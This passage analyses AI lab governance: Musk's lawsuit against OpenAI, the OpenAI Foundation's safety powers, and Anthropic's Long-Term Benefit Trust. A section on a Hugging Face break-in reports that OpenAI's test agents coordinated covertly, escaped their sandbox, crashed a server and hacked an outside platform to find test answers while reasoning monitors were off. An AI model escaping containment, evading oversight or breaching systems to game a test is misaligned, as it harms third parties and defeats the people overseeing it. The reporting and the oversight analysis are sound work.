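This evidence supports the claim that Musk relied on promises, but it is less clear that he made them a condition of his gifts. The assurances came in late 2017, after most of the $5 million payments, and enthusiasm for a structure is not a promise to keep it forever. Musk's own proposal to use Tesla as a "cash cow" suggests that he was willing to consider commercial arrangements. OpenAI's nonprofit also still exists, though in 2019 it moved nearly all its intellectual property and all its employees into a company that investors could profit from. Musk therefore needed an implied purpose wide enough to forbid that move.

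### The rulings before trial

Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case, and filed again in federal court in August. He and his company xAI eventually made 26 claims, many of which the judge dismissed early. California's attorney general refused to let him sue on the state's behalf.

In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers declined to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. She called the emails "highly suggestive", but thought it was a "toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust (Law360, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). If they had, she wrote, the balance "would certainly tip" towards Musk (Fortune, 2025). That October Musk abandoned his claim that he and the founders had an implied contract, and relied instead on unjust enrichment, the principle that people must give back a benefit they have no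 right to keep.

OpenAI then asked the judge to reject the remaining claims without a trial. It argued that Musk had no standing because California courts had traditionally let donors sue only if they had kept some right to get the property back. The second *Restatement* of trust law, from 1959, expressly barred the person who creates a charitable trust from suing to enforce it, but the third, published in 2012, allows it. OpenAI replied that no California court had adopted the change. Gonzalez Rogers found that the state's courts generally follow the updated version, and that Musk had standing both as the trust's creator and because he had a special interest in it.

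OpenAI also argued that Musk had given up any legal interest when he paid the money to intermediaries. It cited *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), in which a donor failed to show standing to sue a donor-advised fund over its fees. The judge thought the cases were different because Pinkert had no right to advise on fees, whereas Musk had used his right to recommend gifts to OpenAI and was suing the charity that received them.

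The ruling on standing helps donors considerably, since most courts do not let them sue. But it comes from a single trial judge, and other courts need not follow it.

The second dispute was about whether the gifts had a specific purpose. Musk said he had given on the terms that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. OpenAI answered that these were just its own public commitments, so the gifts were for its general purposes and created no trust. The judge found enough conflicting evidence for a trial, and rejected the idea that a donor's conditions must go beyond the charity's existing mission. For example, a gift for medical research can create a trust even when the recipient is a research hospital.

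OpenAI had the stronger argument about the comparison with hospitals. A hospital can't spend a gift for research on its other activities, such as treating patients, while a request that a charity carry on as before does not single out any activity. But the judge's conclusion is still sensible. A donor who likes a charity as it is may have good reason to pay for a promise that it will not change, and that promise is useful only when the managers want to break it.

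### The verdict and the appeal

The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal. OpenAI's lawyers said the donations were not specific enough to create a trust. They also pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the company was worth about $200 billion, as reported in Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

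On 18 May, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that she dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as "untimely".

The trust claim had a three-year limit. Musk filed in August 2024, so he was too late if he knew, or should have known, of the alleged breach before August 2021. Plenty of evidence suggested that he did. He testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled". Altman sent him the proposed terms of the for-profit arm in 2018 and a draft announcement in 2019. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk replied that the change had been gradual and that he understood its extent only in 2023, when Microsoft agreed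 to invest another $10 billion. He said, for example, that OpenAI had advertised a cap on investors' profits without telling him that the cap was above $250 billion.

The jurors answered only the questions about time limits, as shown on the verdict form reproduced by The Decoder (2026). They did not decide whether OpenAI had an implied purpose or had broken one, so neither can OpenAI cite the verdict as approval of its restructuring, nor can Musk cite it as proof that a trust existed.

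Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem for unwritten purposes. A charity usually breaks a written rule on a specific date, but its commitment to openness or to nonprofit values can weaken over several years. By the time a donor has enough evidence to persuade a judge, it may be too late to sue. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, from the University of Western Australia, concludes that the case shows how difficult it is to rely on private individuals to enforce the rules of nonprofits.

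Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. He could not do so immediately because a party normally has to wait for the whole case to finish, and his competition claims against OpenAI and Microsoft were still before the trial court. On 19 May he asked Gonzalez Rogers for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. As of August 2026 she had not granted it and he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. She had also appointed a mediator to help settle the entire dispute. An appeal would probably address only the question of when a reasonable donor should have realised that OpenAI had changed, so even if Musk won, the court might need another trial to decide whether there was ever a trust.

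## Whether OpenAI's foundation can put the mission first in running the company

No court has yet found that an unwritten purpose binds OpenAI, so its directors' duties depend mainly on its certificates of incorporation and on what it promised two attorneys general in October 2025. The memorandum of understanding that OpenAI's nonprofit signed with the California Attorney General (2025) is the fuller record of those promises. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained very similar commitments before agreeing not to object to the restructuring. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists them.

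On paper, these commitments give the OpenAI Foundation enough power over OpenAI Group PBC to put the mission first on safety, but the first year produced much less evidence that it uses that power.

### What the Foundation can stop

The Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, with the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, but the memorandum doesn't describe that power as "sole", so other stockholders may be able to remove directors too.

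The Foundation's own directors have a duty only to the mission, because Paragraph 5 requires them to act "in support and furtherance of the Mission" and mentions no duty to investors or to any country.

Under paragraph 7, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or its governance guidelines, sell material assets, or issue new shares that carry votes for directors (with an exception for some acquisitions). It also needs approval for changes to its certificate that would particularly harm the Class N shares. These vetoes stop the company from escaping the Foundation's control, but they don't cover ordinary business decisions, such as setting a budget, signing up a customer or starting to train a model. If the Foundation disliked such a decision, it could act through its safety committee or take the drastic step of replacing the directors.

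Paragraph 19 requires the Foundation to give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a material reduction in its Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice does not give the attorney general a veto, but three weeks is long enough to go to court. Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's consent.

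### A stricter rule for safety

Under paragraph 8, the company's certificate must require its directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on "safety and security issues". On all other matters, the directors still balance the mission against other interests. Jennings said the commitments would ensure the "ongoing primacy" of the nonprofit's public safety mission throughout OpenAI. That overstates their effect, since the mission takes priority over investors' interests only on safety and security issues.

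The memorandum does not define "safety and security", and Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. Paragraph 9 of the memorandum refers to safety processes for "model development and deployment", so the phrase must cover more than the final decision to release a model.

Suppose the company can train its next model in two ways, and the cheaper one makes the model's reasoning harder to monitor. The directors must ignore the savings if this is a safety question, but may weigh them if it is an engineering question. The directors presumably decide which it is, at least at first, so they could consider the money by calling it an engineering question.

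The clause might also face a legal challenge. The memorandum relies on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which puts the board in charge of a company except where the law or the certificate provides otherwise. A stockholder could argue that the rules for public benefit corporations require directors to balance competing interests and make no exception for safety. OpenAI's directors would probably win, because the student-lending ruling of July 2026 deferred to the boards of such corporations, although it did not involve a clause like this one.

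A more practical weakness is that the clause applies to directors, while employees make most decisions about testing. An engineer who restarts a risky test to meet a deadline does not breach it. The directors would be accountable for that decision under their duty of oversight, which is much easier to satisfy than the clause.

### The committee that can halt a release

The Foundation's strongest tool is its board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Paragraph 11 lets the SSC require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Under paragraph 9, the company must also sign a contract that gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

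The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. The Foundation must tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority but does not need permission, so the Foundation's board could weaken its own committee after giving notice.

OpenAI has not published the contract or the September 2024 board resolution that first set out the powers of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), so outsiders cannot tell which decisions need the SSC's approval or what happens if the committee does not respond. The attorney general is entitled to a copy of the contract.

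The SSC's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. The Foundation had hired people to make grants but had no chief executive as of September 2026. Paragraph 13 should make any staff shortage easy to fix, because it requires the company to supply, free of charge, the people and technology the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is needed. If the committee is short of staff, the Foundation's directors therefore bear much of the responsibility.

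Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may mean little. But the campaign is right that it fits badly with a structure that lets a nonprofit committee overrule the company on safety.

### Nearly the same people on both boards

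Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to the critics' website *OpenAI Report Card*. They owe their loyalty to the mission when they act for the Foundation, but as company directors they must also weigh investors' returns, except on safety issues.

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, which makes the Foundation's power to remove company directors awkward to use. If the company's board seemed to be giving the mission too little weight, those nine would be judging themselves. Assuming the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, the two directors with no seat at the company would need four of the nine to vote with them.

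The memorandum permits the overlap without giving a reason. One practical argument for it is that directors on both boards see the company's plans early. A fully separate Foundation board would depend on the company for information, and the memorandum responds to this problem by giving Kolter access to the company's meetings. Shared directors can also act on safety at once, without a dispute between two boards.

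Critics answer that information is little use to directors who have a reason not to act on it. The *Report Card* argues that it was "never realistic" to expect people seeking a higher valuation for the company to put its charitable mission ahead of profit. Kolter's rights also weaken the argument from information, since they show that a director can follow the company's business without joining its board. The Foundation could ask for the same access for other directors.

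The memorandum deals with the conflict in two modest ways. Paragraph 14 required that, within a year, at least one director besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board. Paragraph 21 requires annual training for directors who serve on both boards, so that they understand that their duties are "to the mission, not to private or other interests". That describes their duty to the Foundation well but not their duty to the company, since Delaware law requires them to weigh stockholders' interests on most questions. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give the training.

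Some directors have financial interests in companies that do business with OpenAI. The *Report Card* lists a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, signed about two months after the memorandum, and says that two directors, Sam Altman and Adam D'Angelo, held shares in Cerebras. It also says that Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The *Report Card* calls the pattern self-dealing. A financial interest does not prove a breach of duty, because disinterested directors may have approved a fair contract. However, paragraph 15 lets the company's board decide which of its members are independent, and OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy.

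### The break-in at Hugging Face

The structure's hardest test came in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was running experimental models as agents to measure their hacking skills inside a sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to have no internet access. Not For Private Gain reconstructed what happened from OpenAI's reports and press coverage.

- **12 May:** Agents that were meant to be isolated from one another began to communicate on an improvised message board.
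- **27 June:** OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required".
- **4 July:** The agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed the tests. The agents soon found another way to communicate and get online.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that someone had broken into its systems.
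- **21 July:** OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible.

About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and said they had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack. It later acknowledged that the software it uses to monitor models' written reasoning had not been running on these tests.

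Resuming the tests on 7 July was a safety decision by any sensible definition. If the company's directors had made it, they could have considered only the mission. But nothing public shows that a director made the decision or knew about it. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI has said only that the committee is overseeing the investigation that followed.

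The power to halt a release would not have helped, because the company had not tried to release these models. The SSC could probably have stopped the tests under its wider power to require safety measures, but only if it knew about them. Its members made a serious mistake if they did know. If they didn't, the structure has a deeper problem, because even directors who care only about the mission cannot act on warnings they don't receive.

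### Delays, a shelved model and a new director

The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, which Not For Private Gain quotes from the trial transcript. He said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back.

This shows that the SSC has done more than approve whatever the company put before it. But in the quoted testimony, Kolter does not identify the models or say how long the delays were. The committee has had its powers since September 2024, so one or both requests may have come before the restructuring. The company's lack of resistance may reflect respect for the committee, or the committee may never have asked for anything very expensive.

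Much less is public about the Foundation's part in the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, cites the model as one that the company held back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. It adds that the company's decisions "may be" reviewed by an internal advisory group and overseen by the SSC. That wording is loose, since the SSC has a contractual right of approval, though perhaps the company means only that small decisions do not go that far. Outsiders do not know whether the SSC ordered this decision, approved it or was only told about it.

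OpenAI's leaders also say that they paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and that this hurt the company's competitive position, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Decisions like these count in favour of the company's management. They are weaker evidence about the Foundation, because its power matters most when management wants to go ahead and the mission requires it to stop.

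On 9 September, the Foundation's board added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who joined the SSC and has no seat on the company's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, while stressing that these were subjective beliefs. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

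The appointment came seven weeks before the deadline in paragraph 14. That paragraph refers to a "current" director, which might have required moving someone off the company's board, but the critics accept that a new director meets the requirement. The *Report Card* suspects a public-relations move, given the uproar over Hugging Face. The motive matters less than what Christiano can do. Because he thinks the danger is so acute, he is likely to ask the company difficult questions, and he has no duty to its investors. He still has only one vote on the committee and one of eleven on the board.

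### How critics and OpenAI judge the first year

Not For Private Gain went through 20 of the commitments in its September assessment, published before it could take account of Christiano's appointment.

| Verdict | Commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation appoints the company's directors; the SSC can require safety measures |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | The SSC has a contractual right of approval; its chair can attend company board meetings |
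| Partially compliant | 1 | OpenAI reduces risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Directors consider only the mission on safety; the Foundation gets the staff it needs |
| Uncertain | 1 | Independent directors run the company's audit, pay and nominating committees |
| To be determined | 2 | A second director serves only the Foundation; the company reports publicly on its mission |

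The campaign could confirm only a quarter of the commitments from public evidence. The eight it presumed compliant include some of the most important, such as the SSC's right of approval. Its doubts about the mission-only rule rest on the Hugging Face affair and similar incidents. These suggest poor safety practice, but they do not show what any director considered, because carelessness can cause the same incidents as greed.

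The campaign's criticism of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for deciding when a model is safe to release, is easier to check. OpenAI had last updated the framework in April 2025, although the document calls for a review at least once a year, so it omitted the new corporate structure and the SSC's power to halt a release. OpenAI had also promised in the framework to add further safeguards before any model reached a "Critical" level of capability. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had said in August that it would update the framework and slow its training in the meantime, but the campaign objected that the company was devising safeguards as it needed them.

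The *Report Card*, published in October, is harsher. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent", and reports that the company had dissolved four safety teams in roughly two years, the latest just before the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI's own account focuses on what the company has changed since July. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, runs monitors on all internal uses that involve tools, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to the public. It also has its strongest models try to escape from the new sandboxes. These substantial improvements address many of the engineering criticisms, but they leave open the governance question of whether anyone outside management could have forced OpenAI to make them.

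Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain when its Safety and Security Committee had used its powers, what staff the committee had, and whether it had reviewed the Pentagon contract. The company's first annual report on its mission would be the natural place to answer. Paragraph 17 requires a fully public report at least once a year. OpenAI had published none by September, and the first was due around the end of October.

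### California's lawsuit

When the restructuring went ahead, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). On 16 November 2026 he sued both the Foundation and the company. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

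Bonta claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safeguards, and that its testing is a public nuisance. He does not claim that OpenAI breached the memorandum or a charitable trust. He can win without proving that any director considered the wrong interests, so the case could change how OpenAI tests its models without settling whether the Foundation put the mission first. He could bring a separate claim under the memorandum in the same San Francisco court.

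OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the more than 80 incidents are the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the allegations.

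The complaint also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. Bonta's office served a subpoena in September and says it received little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the office says it does not know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. Yet paragraph 18 of the memorandum entitles the attorney general to quarterly meetings with the company's senior staff and to timely information about its operations. If the allegation is true, the meetings did not give Bonta what he needed, which is a bad sign for a structure that relies on public officials to watch it.

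OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the attack and would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also entered other organisations' systems without permission, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case arguably the most serious.

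The suit seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations, the Foundation would owe $200,000, about a millionth of the value of its stake in the company. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, but the requests for binding orders and the surrender of profits pose a greater threat.

California's complaint against the Foundation also quotes a warning about a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI, and attributes it to current and former OpenAI employees. The sentence matches, word for word, Christiano's statement on joining the Foundation's board. Delaware, whose law governs the directors' duties, is not a party to the case.

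### What a share listing would change

OpenAI filed confidential papers for a stock market listing in June 2026 and now plans to list in 2027, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. The Foundation's power to appoint directors comes from its Class N shares, so it should survive a listing as long as the Foundation keeps those shares and their terms stay the same. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to confirm publicly that this power and the SSC's contractual rights will survive. A listing would require 21 days' notice to the attorney general only if it involved one of the changes in paragraph 19, such as a cut in the Class N rights.

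If OpenAI listed on a national exchange, far more investors would be able to sue over the balancing duty. At the $1.25 trillion valuation it was seeking in its latest funding round, the shares that plaintiffs must hold would fall from about $25 billion to $2 million. The certificate requires directors to ignore investors' interests on safety questions, so investors who lost money because of a delay could not complain about that, but they could argue that the delay was not a safety question. A judge might then have to define "safety and security" in a case brought by investors who want a narrow definition.

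Commercial pressure on OpenAI is already growing. On 3 December its president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that the company would face more scrutiny of its business results once it was public, and that most projects should aim for results within about six months. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), which relays the American reports, adds that annualised revenue was about 20% below the company's internal target for the quarter, largely because its newest model, GPT-6.2, attracted less interest than expected. This pressure will make the next delay harder for the board to approve than the last one.

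A listing could also make the Foundation's powers easier to examine. American securities rules generally require a company to file its certificate of incorporation and material contracts with its prospectus. If the SSC's contract is among them, investors and the public will be able to see which decisions need the committee's approval.

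## What Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is bound to pursue

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, a change that OpenAI is still planning. It had to disclose in its prospectus who chooses its directors and who can overrule that choice. Much of that disclosure concerns its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Anthropic describes the LTBT's trustees as having to care about stockholders' returns as well as the mission, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's directors owe their duty to the mission alone.

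### The trust and its trustees

An early version of the trust appeared in Anthropic's 2021 investment documents as the "Long-Term Benefit Committee". The company and its lawyers then spent two years turning the committee into a trust. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who designed the trust for the company, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) as a common-law purpose trust under Delaware law. Five trustees make the decisions. A Delaware trust institution serves as an administrative trustee, with only the duties needed to keep the trust under Delaware's courts and law.

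Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search, and the trustees now elect their own successors. They must first consult the company's directors and chief executive and consider their views. Terms last one year. Morley and colleagues say this makes trustees answer regularly to their peers, though it also makes a lone dissenter easy to drop.

The trustees own no shares in Anthropic. The trust's single Class T share pays nothing, and the trustees cannot sell it. A delay that cost Anthropic's stockholders $1 billion would therefore cost the trust nothing. The same loss at OpenAI would cost its Foundation about $260 million, based on the 26% stake it held after the restructuring. In this respect, the trust would be better placed than the Foundation to order an expensive delay, if it had the power to do so.

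### Three seats, and a fourth that needs consent

The Trust's main power is to elect and remove directors. In 2023 it could fill one of the board's five seats. It gained the right to fill a second in July 2024 and a third that November, because Anthropic had raised enough money to bring the dates forward.

The board now has seven seats. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report on the filing, explains how they are filled. The trust elects three directors, and the other shareholders elect three. The trust also nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives the trust four seats, which is formally correct but makes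 the trust sound stronger than it is.

Suppose the trustees want directors who will delay a model, and the founders want to release it. The trustees can replace their own three directors at once. But a new seventh director needs both the trust's nomination and the committee's agreement, so neither the trustees nor the founders can fill that seat alone. If there is no agreement, the current director stays and may cast the deciding vote. The trust's majority therefore depends on a director whom both sides have accepted.

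Under Nasdaq's rules, Anthropic is a "controlled company" because the trust has power over most of the board, so it doesn't need an independent nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee. In that role, she can help limit the trust's control of the board.

The trustees do not run the company. NDTV Profit points out that, under the terms in the prospectus, they cannot themselves dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. They would need a board majority willing to do it, which again may depend on the seventh director. An Anthropic spokesperson had said much the same in 2023, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. At the time, investors and customers were asking whether Anthropic could suffer a crisis like the one after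 Altman's dismissal. The company's general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought such a crisis was possible.

The disclosed terms also don't let the trustees halt a release, which OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can do. The trustees receive advance notice of some major corporate actions and may ask for any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information, or if the cost would be clearly unreasonable. Anthropic's board has its own safety and risk committee, but its members are company directors, who must balance the mission with stockholders' interests.

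### A duty to balance

The published descriptions agree on what the trustees must use these powers for. Morley and colleagues wrote that trustees must ensure that Anthropic "combines its pursuit of profit with the achievement of the company's mission" and respects the interests of people its conduct affects. Anthropic, in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), called the trust's purpose "the same as that of Anthropic". The 2026 prospectus, quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, lists the same three aims to balance: stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected, and the public benefit.

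The trustees' duties reflect the balancing view, even though the Trust is supposed to protect the mission. In the earlier example, releasing a model early would earn stockholders $1 billion and do $600 million of expected harm to other people. The directors of a mission-only foundation would have good reason to remove a company director who voted to release it for the money. An LTBT trustee could re-elect that director without breaching any duty, since the vote might be a reasonable balance, or could choose someone who would delay the release. But a trustee who accepted only directors who gave profit no weight would probably be in breach.

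The purpose may also explain why the trust is noncharitable. A charity may pursue only charitable purposes, and increasing the wealth of Anthropic's stockholders is not one of them.

Supporters of the mission-only view would object that investors' interests now count twice. Anthropic replies that the trust exists mainly for extreme events, and that it does not expect the trustees to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy. It expects them to make sure the company's leaders have reasons to check future models for catastrophic risks, or to protect those models from hostile states, instead of putting first place in the market above everything else.

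Stockholders already have directors to represent them, so a trustee who wants the whole board to strike a fair balance could reasonably choose people who care mostly about the public. The published purpose allows this but doesn't require it. Other trustees could choose experienced executives with no particular interest in AI safety and be just as faithful to the trust.

The trust agreement sets the exact limits of the duty, but it was not public when Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, obtained Anthropic's founding documents from the state of Delaware and analysed them in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024). The trustees probably have no positive duty to see that the company makes a profit, because a company can weigh its stockholders' interests fairly and still lose money. The agreement could also relax the trustees' duties, since Delaware lets a trust agreement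 restrict almost any of them.

Anthropic has sometimes described the trust in terms closer to the mission-only view. When it announced a new trustee in January 2026, it said the trust helps it achieve its public benefit mission by choosing directors and giving advice. A court might use such a statement to interpret an unclear deed, as California's Supreme Court used the osteopathic college's appeals to donors. But the statement would be weak evidence against a prospectus that says the trustees' independence lets them check that Anthropic is "striking this balance appropriately".

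Anthropic's mission has changed once. Its 2021 certificate committed the company to developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (Willison, 2026). Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit, which better fits a concern with catastrophe. If the trust deed repeats the current wording, amending the certificate again would not change the trustees' purpose. If the deed instead adopts whatever purpose the company has, people who can amend the certificate can also change what the trustees must pursue. None of the published wording mentions a national interest, although some trustees come from security policy.

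### Founder LLC

The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that most votes outside the trust's seats belong to the seven co-founders, whom Anthropic calls "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They act together through Founder LLC, which holds the only Class F share. Anthropic's five classes of stock separate voting rights from financial stakes.

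| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff | One per share; 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | None |
| F | Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes Class T directors | None |

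The Class F share keeps its 50.1% no matter how many new shares Anthropic issues. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four of the seven can normally direct it. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that if no majority agrees, the share's votes generally split in proportion to those of Class A holders.

The founders also vote their own Class A shares, which give each of them 1.6% of the votes, according to Financial Express. Together they can therefore cast about 61.3% of the votes on general matters, although The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) estimates that they own only about 10% of the company. They can elect all three directors whom the trust does not choose.

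If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the Class F share without payment and this control ends. To remain eligible, a founder must keep a minimum shareholding, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO*. Once the founders' control ended, the trust would keep its seats, Class A holders would elect the other directors, and the board would split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Under Delaware's default rule, stockholders can remove the directors of a staggered board only for cause, so the trustees could have to wait years to replace a director they disliked, unless the certificate preserves their power of removal.

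Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T share. The Standard reports that even if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired it, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. That would preserve the directors' duty to balance but not the independent trustees who judge how well they perform it. If the trust's seats then went to a general vote while the Class F share still existed, the founders could elect the entire board.

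### Changing the trust without the trustees

Stockholders can change the trust or take away its powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agrees. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" in 2023 and said the required majority would grow as the trust gained power. It did not publish the exact majorities required, but they were in the certificate that Stein-Perlman obtained.

Until November 2025, either of two majorities was enough. The first was 75% of the general voting power, excluding the trust's own stock. The second required separate simple majorities of the founders' voting common stock, the first round of preferred stock (Series A), and the remaining voting preferred stock. From November 2025, the first required 85%, and the second required 75% of the founders' stock, half of Series A, and 75% of the other voting preferred stock.

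Amending those parts of the certificate also required the votes of 75% of the directors, which meant four on a board of five. Once the trust had filled three seats, at least two of its own directors would have had to agree to weaken it. If the same rule applied to today's board of seven, six directors would have to agree, including at least two of the three whom the trust elects alone. Stockholders who could act without the trustees might therefore still need the votes of directors the trustees elected. Stein-Perlman warned that this protection might not cover changes to the trust agreement itself. Morley and colleagues say that the agreement and the certificate share a single set of amendment procedures, which makes that gap less likely but does not rule it out.

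The old formula must have changed by the time of the listing, because it depended on separate votes by preferred stockholders, and all five of the company's current share classes are common stock. Libnanews reports that the Class T share still has its own amendment conditions. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the first public filing, TheZvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees vote on such special matters through their Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

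The old percentages still help show who holds power now. If changing the trust took 85% of today's general vote, the founders, with 61.3%, would need another 23.7 points, or about three-fifths of the votes other people hold. At 75%, they would need only about a third of those votes. Everyone else together could reach only 38.7%.

If the count covered only Class A, without the Class F share, the founders would hold about 22% of it. They could then block an 85% majority, but not a 75% majority if every other holder voted against them.

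Early critics worried most about Amazon and Google, each of which had a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Both hold Class N shares, which have no general vote. The shares generally become Class A if their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so a hostile investor could acquire votes by buying them. But a $100 billion block at $83 a share is about 1.2 billion shares, which would carry only about 7% of the general vote.

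### Whether the trust is powerless

In 2024 the post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. If stockholders could change or abolish the trust, it might lose its powers when they were needed. The trust's slow start added to this doubt. It was supposed to elect its first director in the autumn of 2023, but Anthropic did not announce one until May 2024. By then two of the five original trustees had left, and nobody had replaced them. One was Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

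Stein-Perlman later softened his criticism of the thresholds. After trying to work out who held which shares, he tentatively concluded that the required majority was very reasonable, but he still wanted Anthropic to publish the trust agreement.

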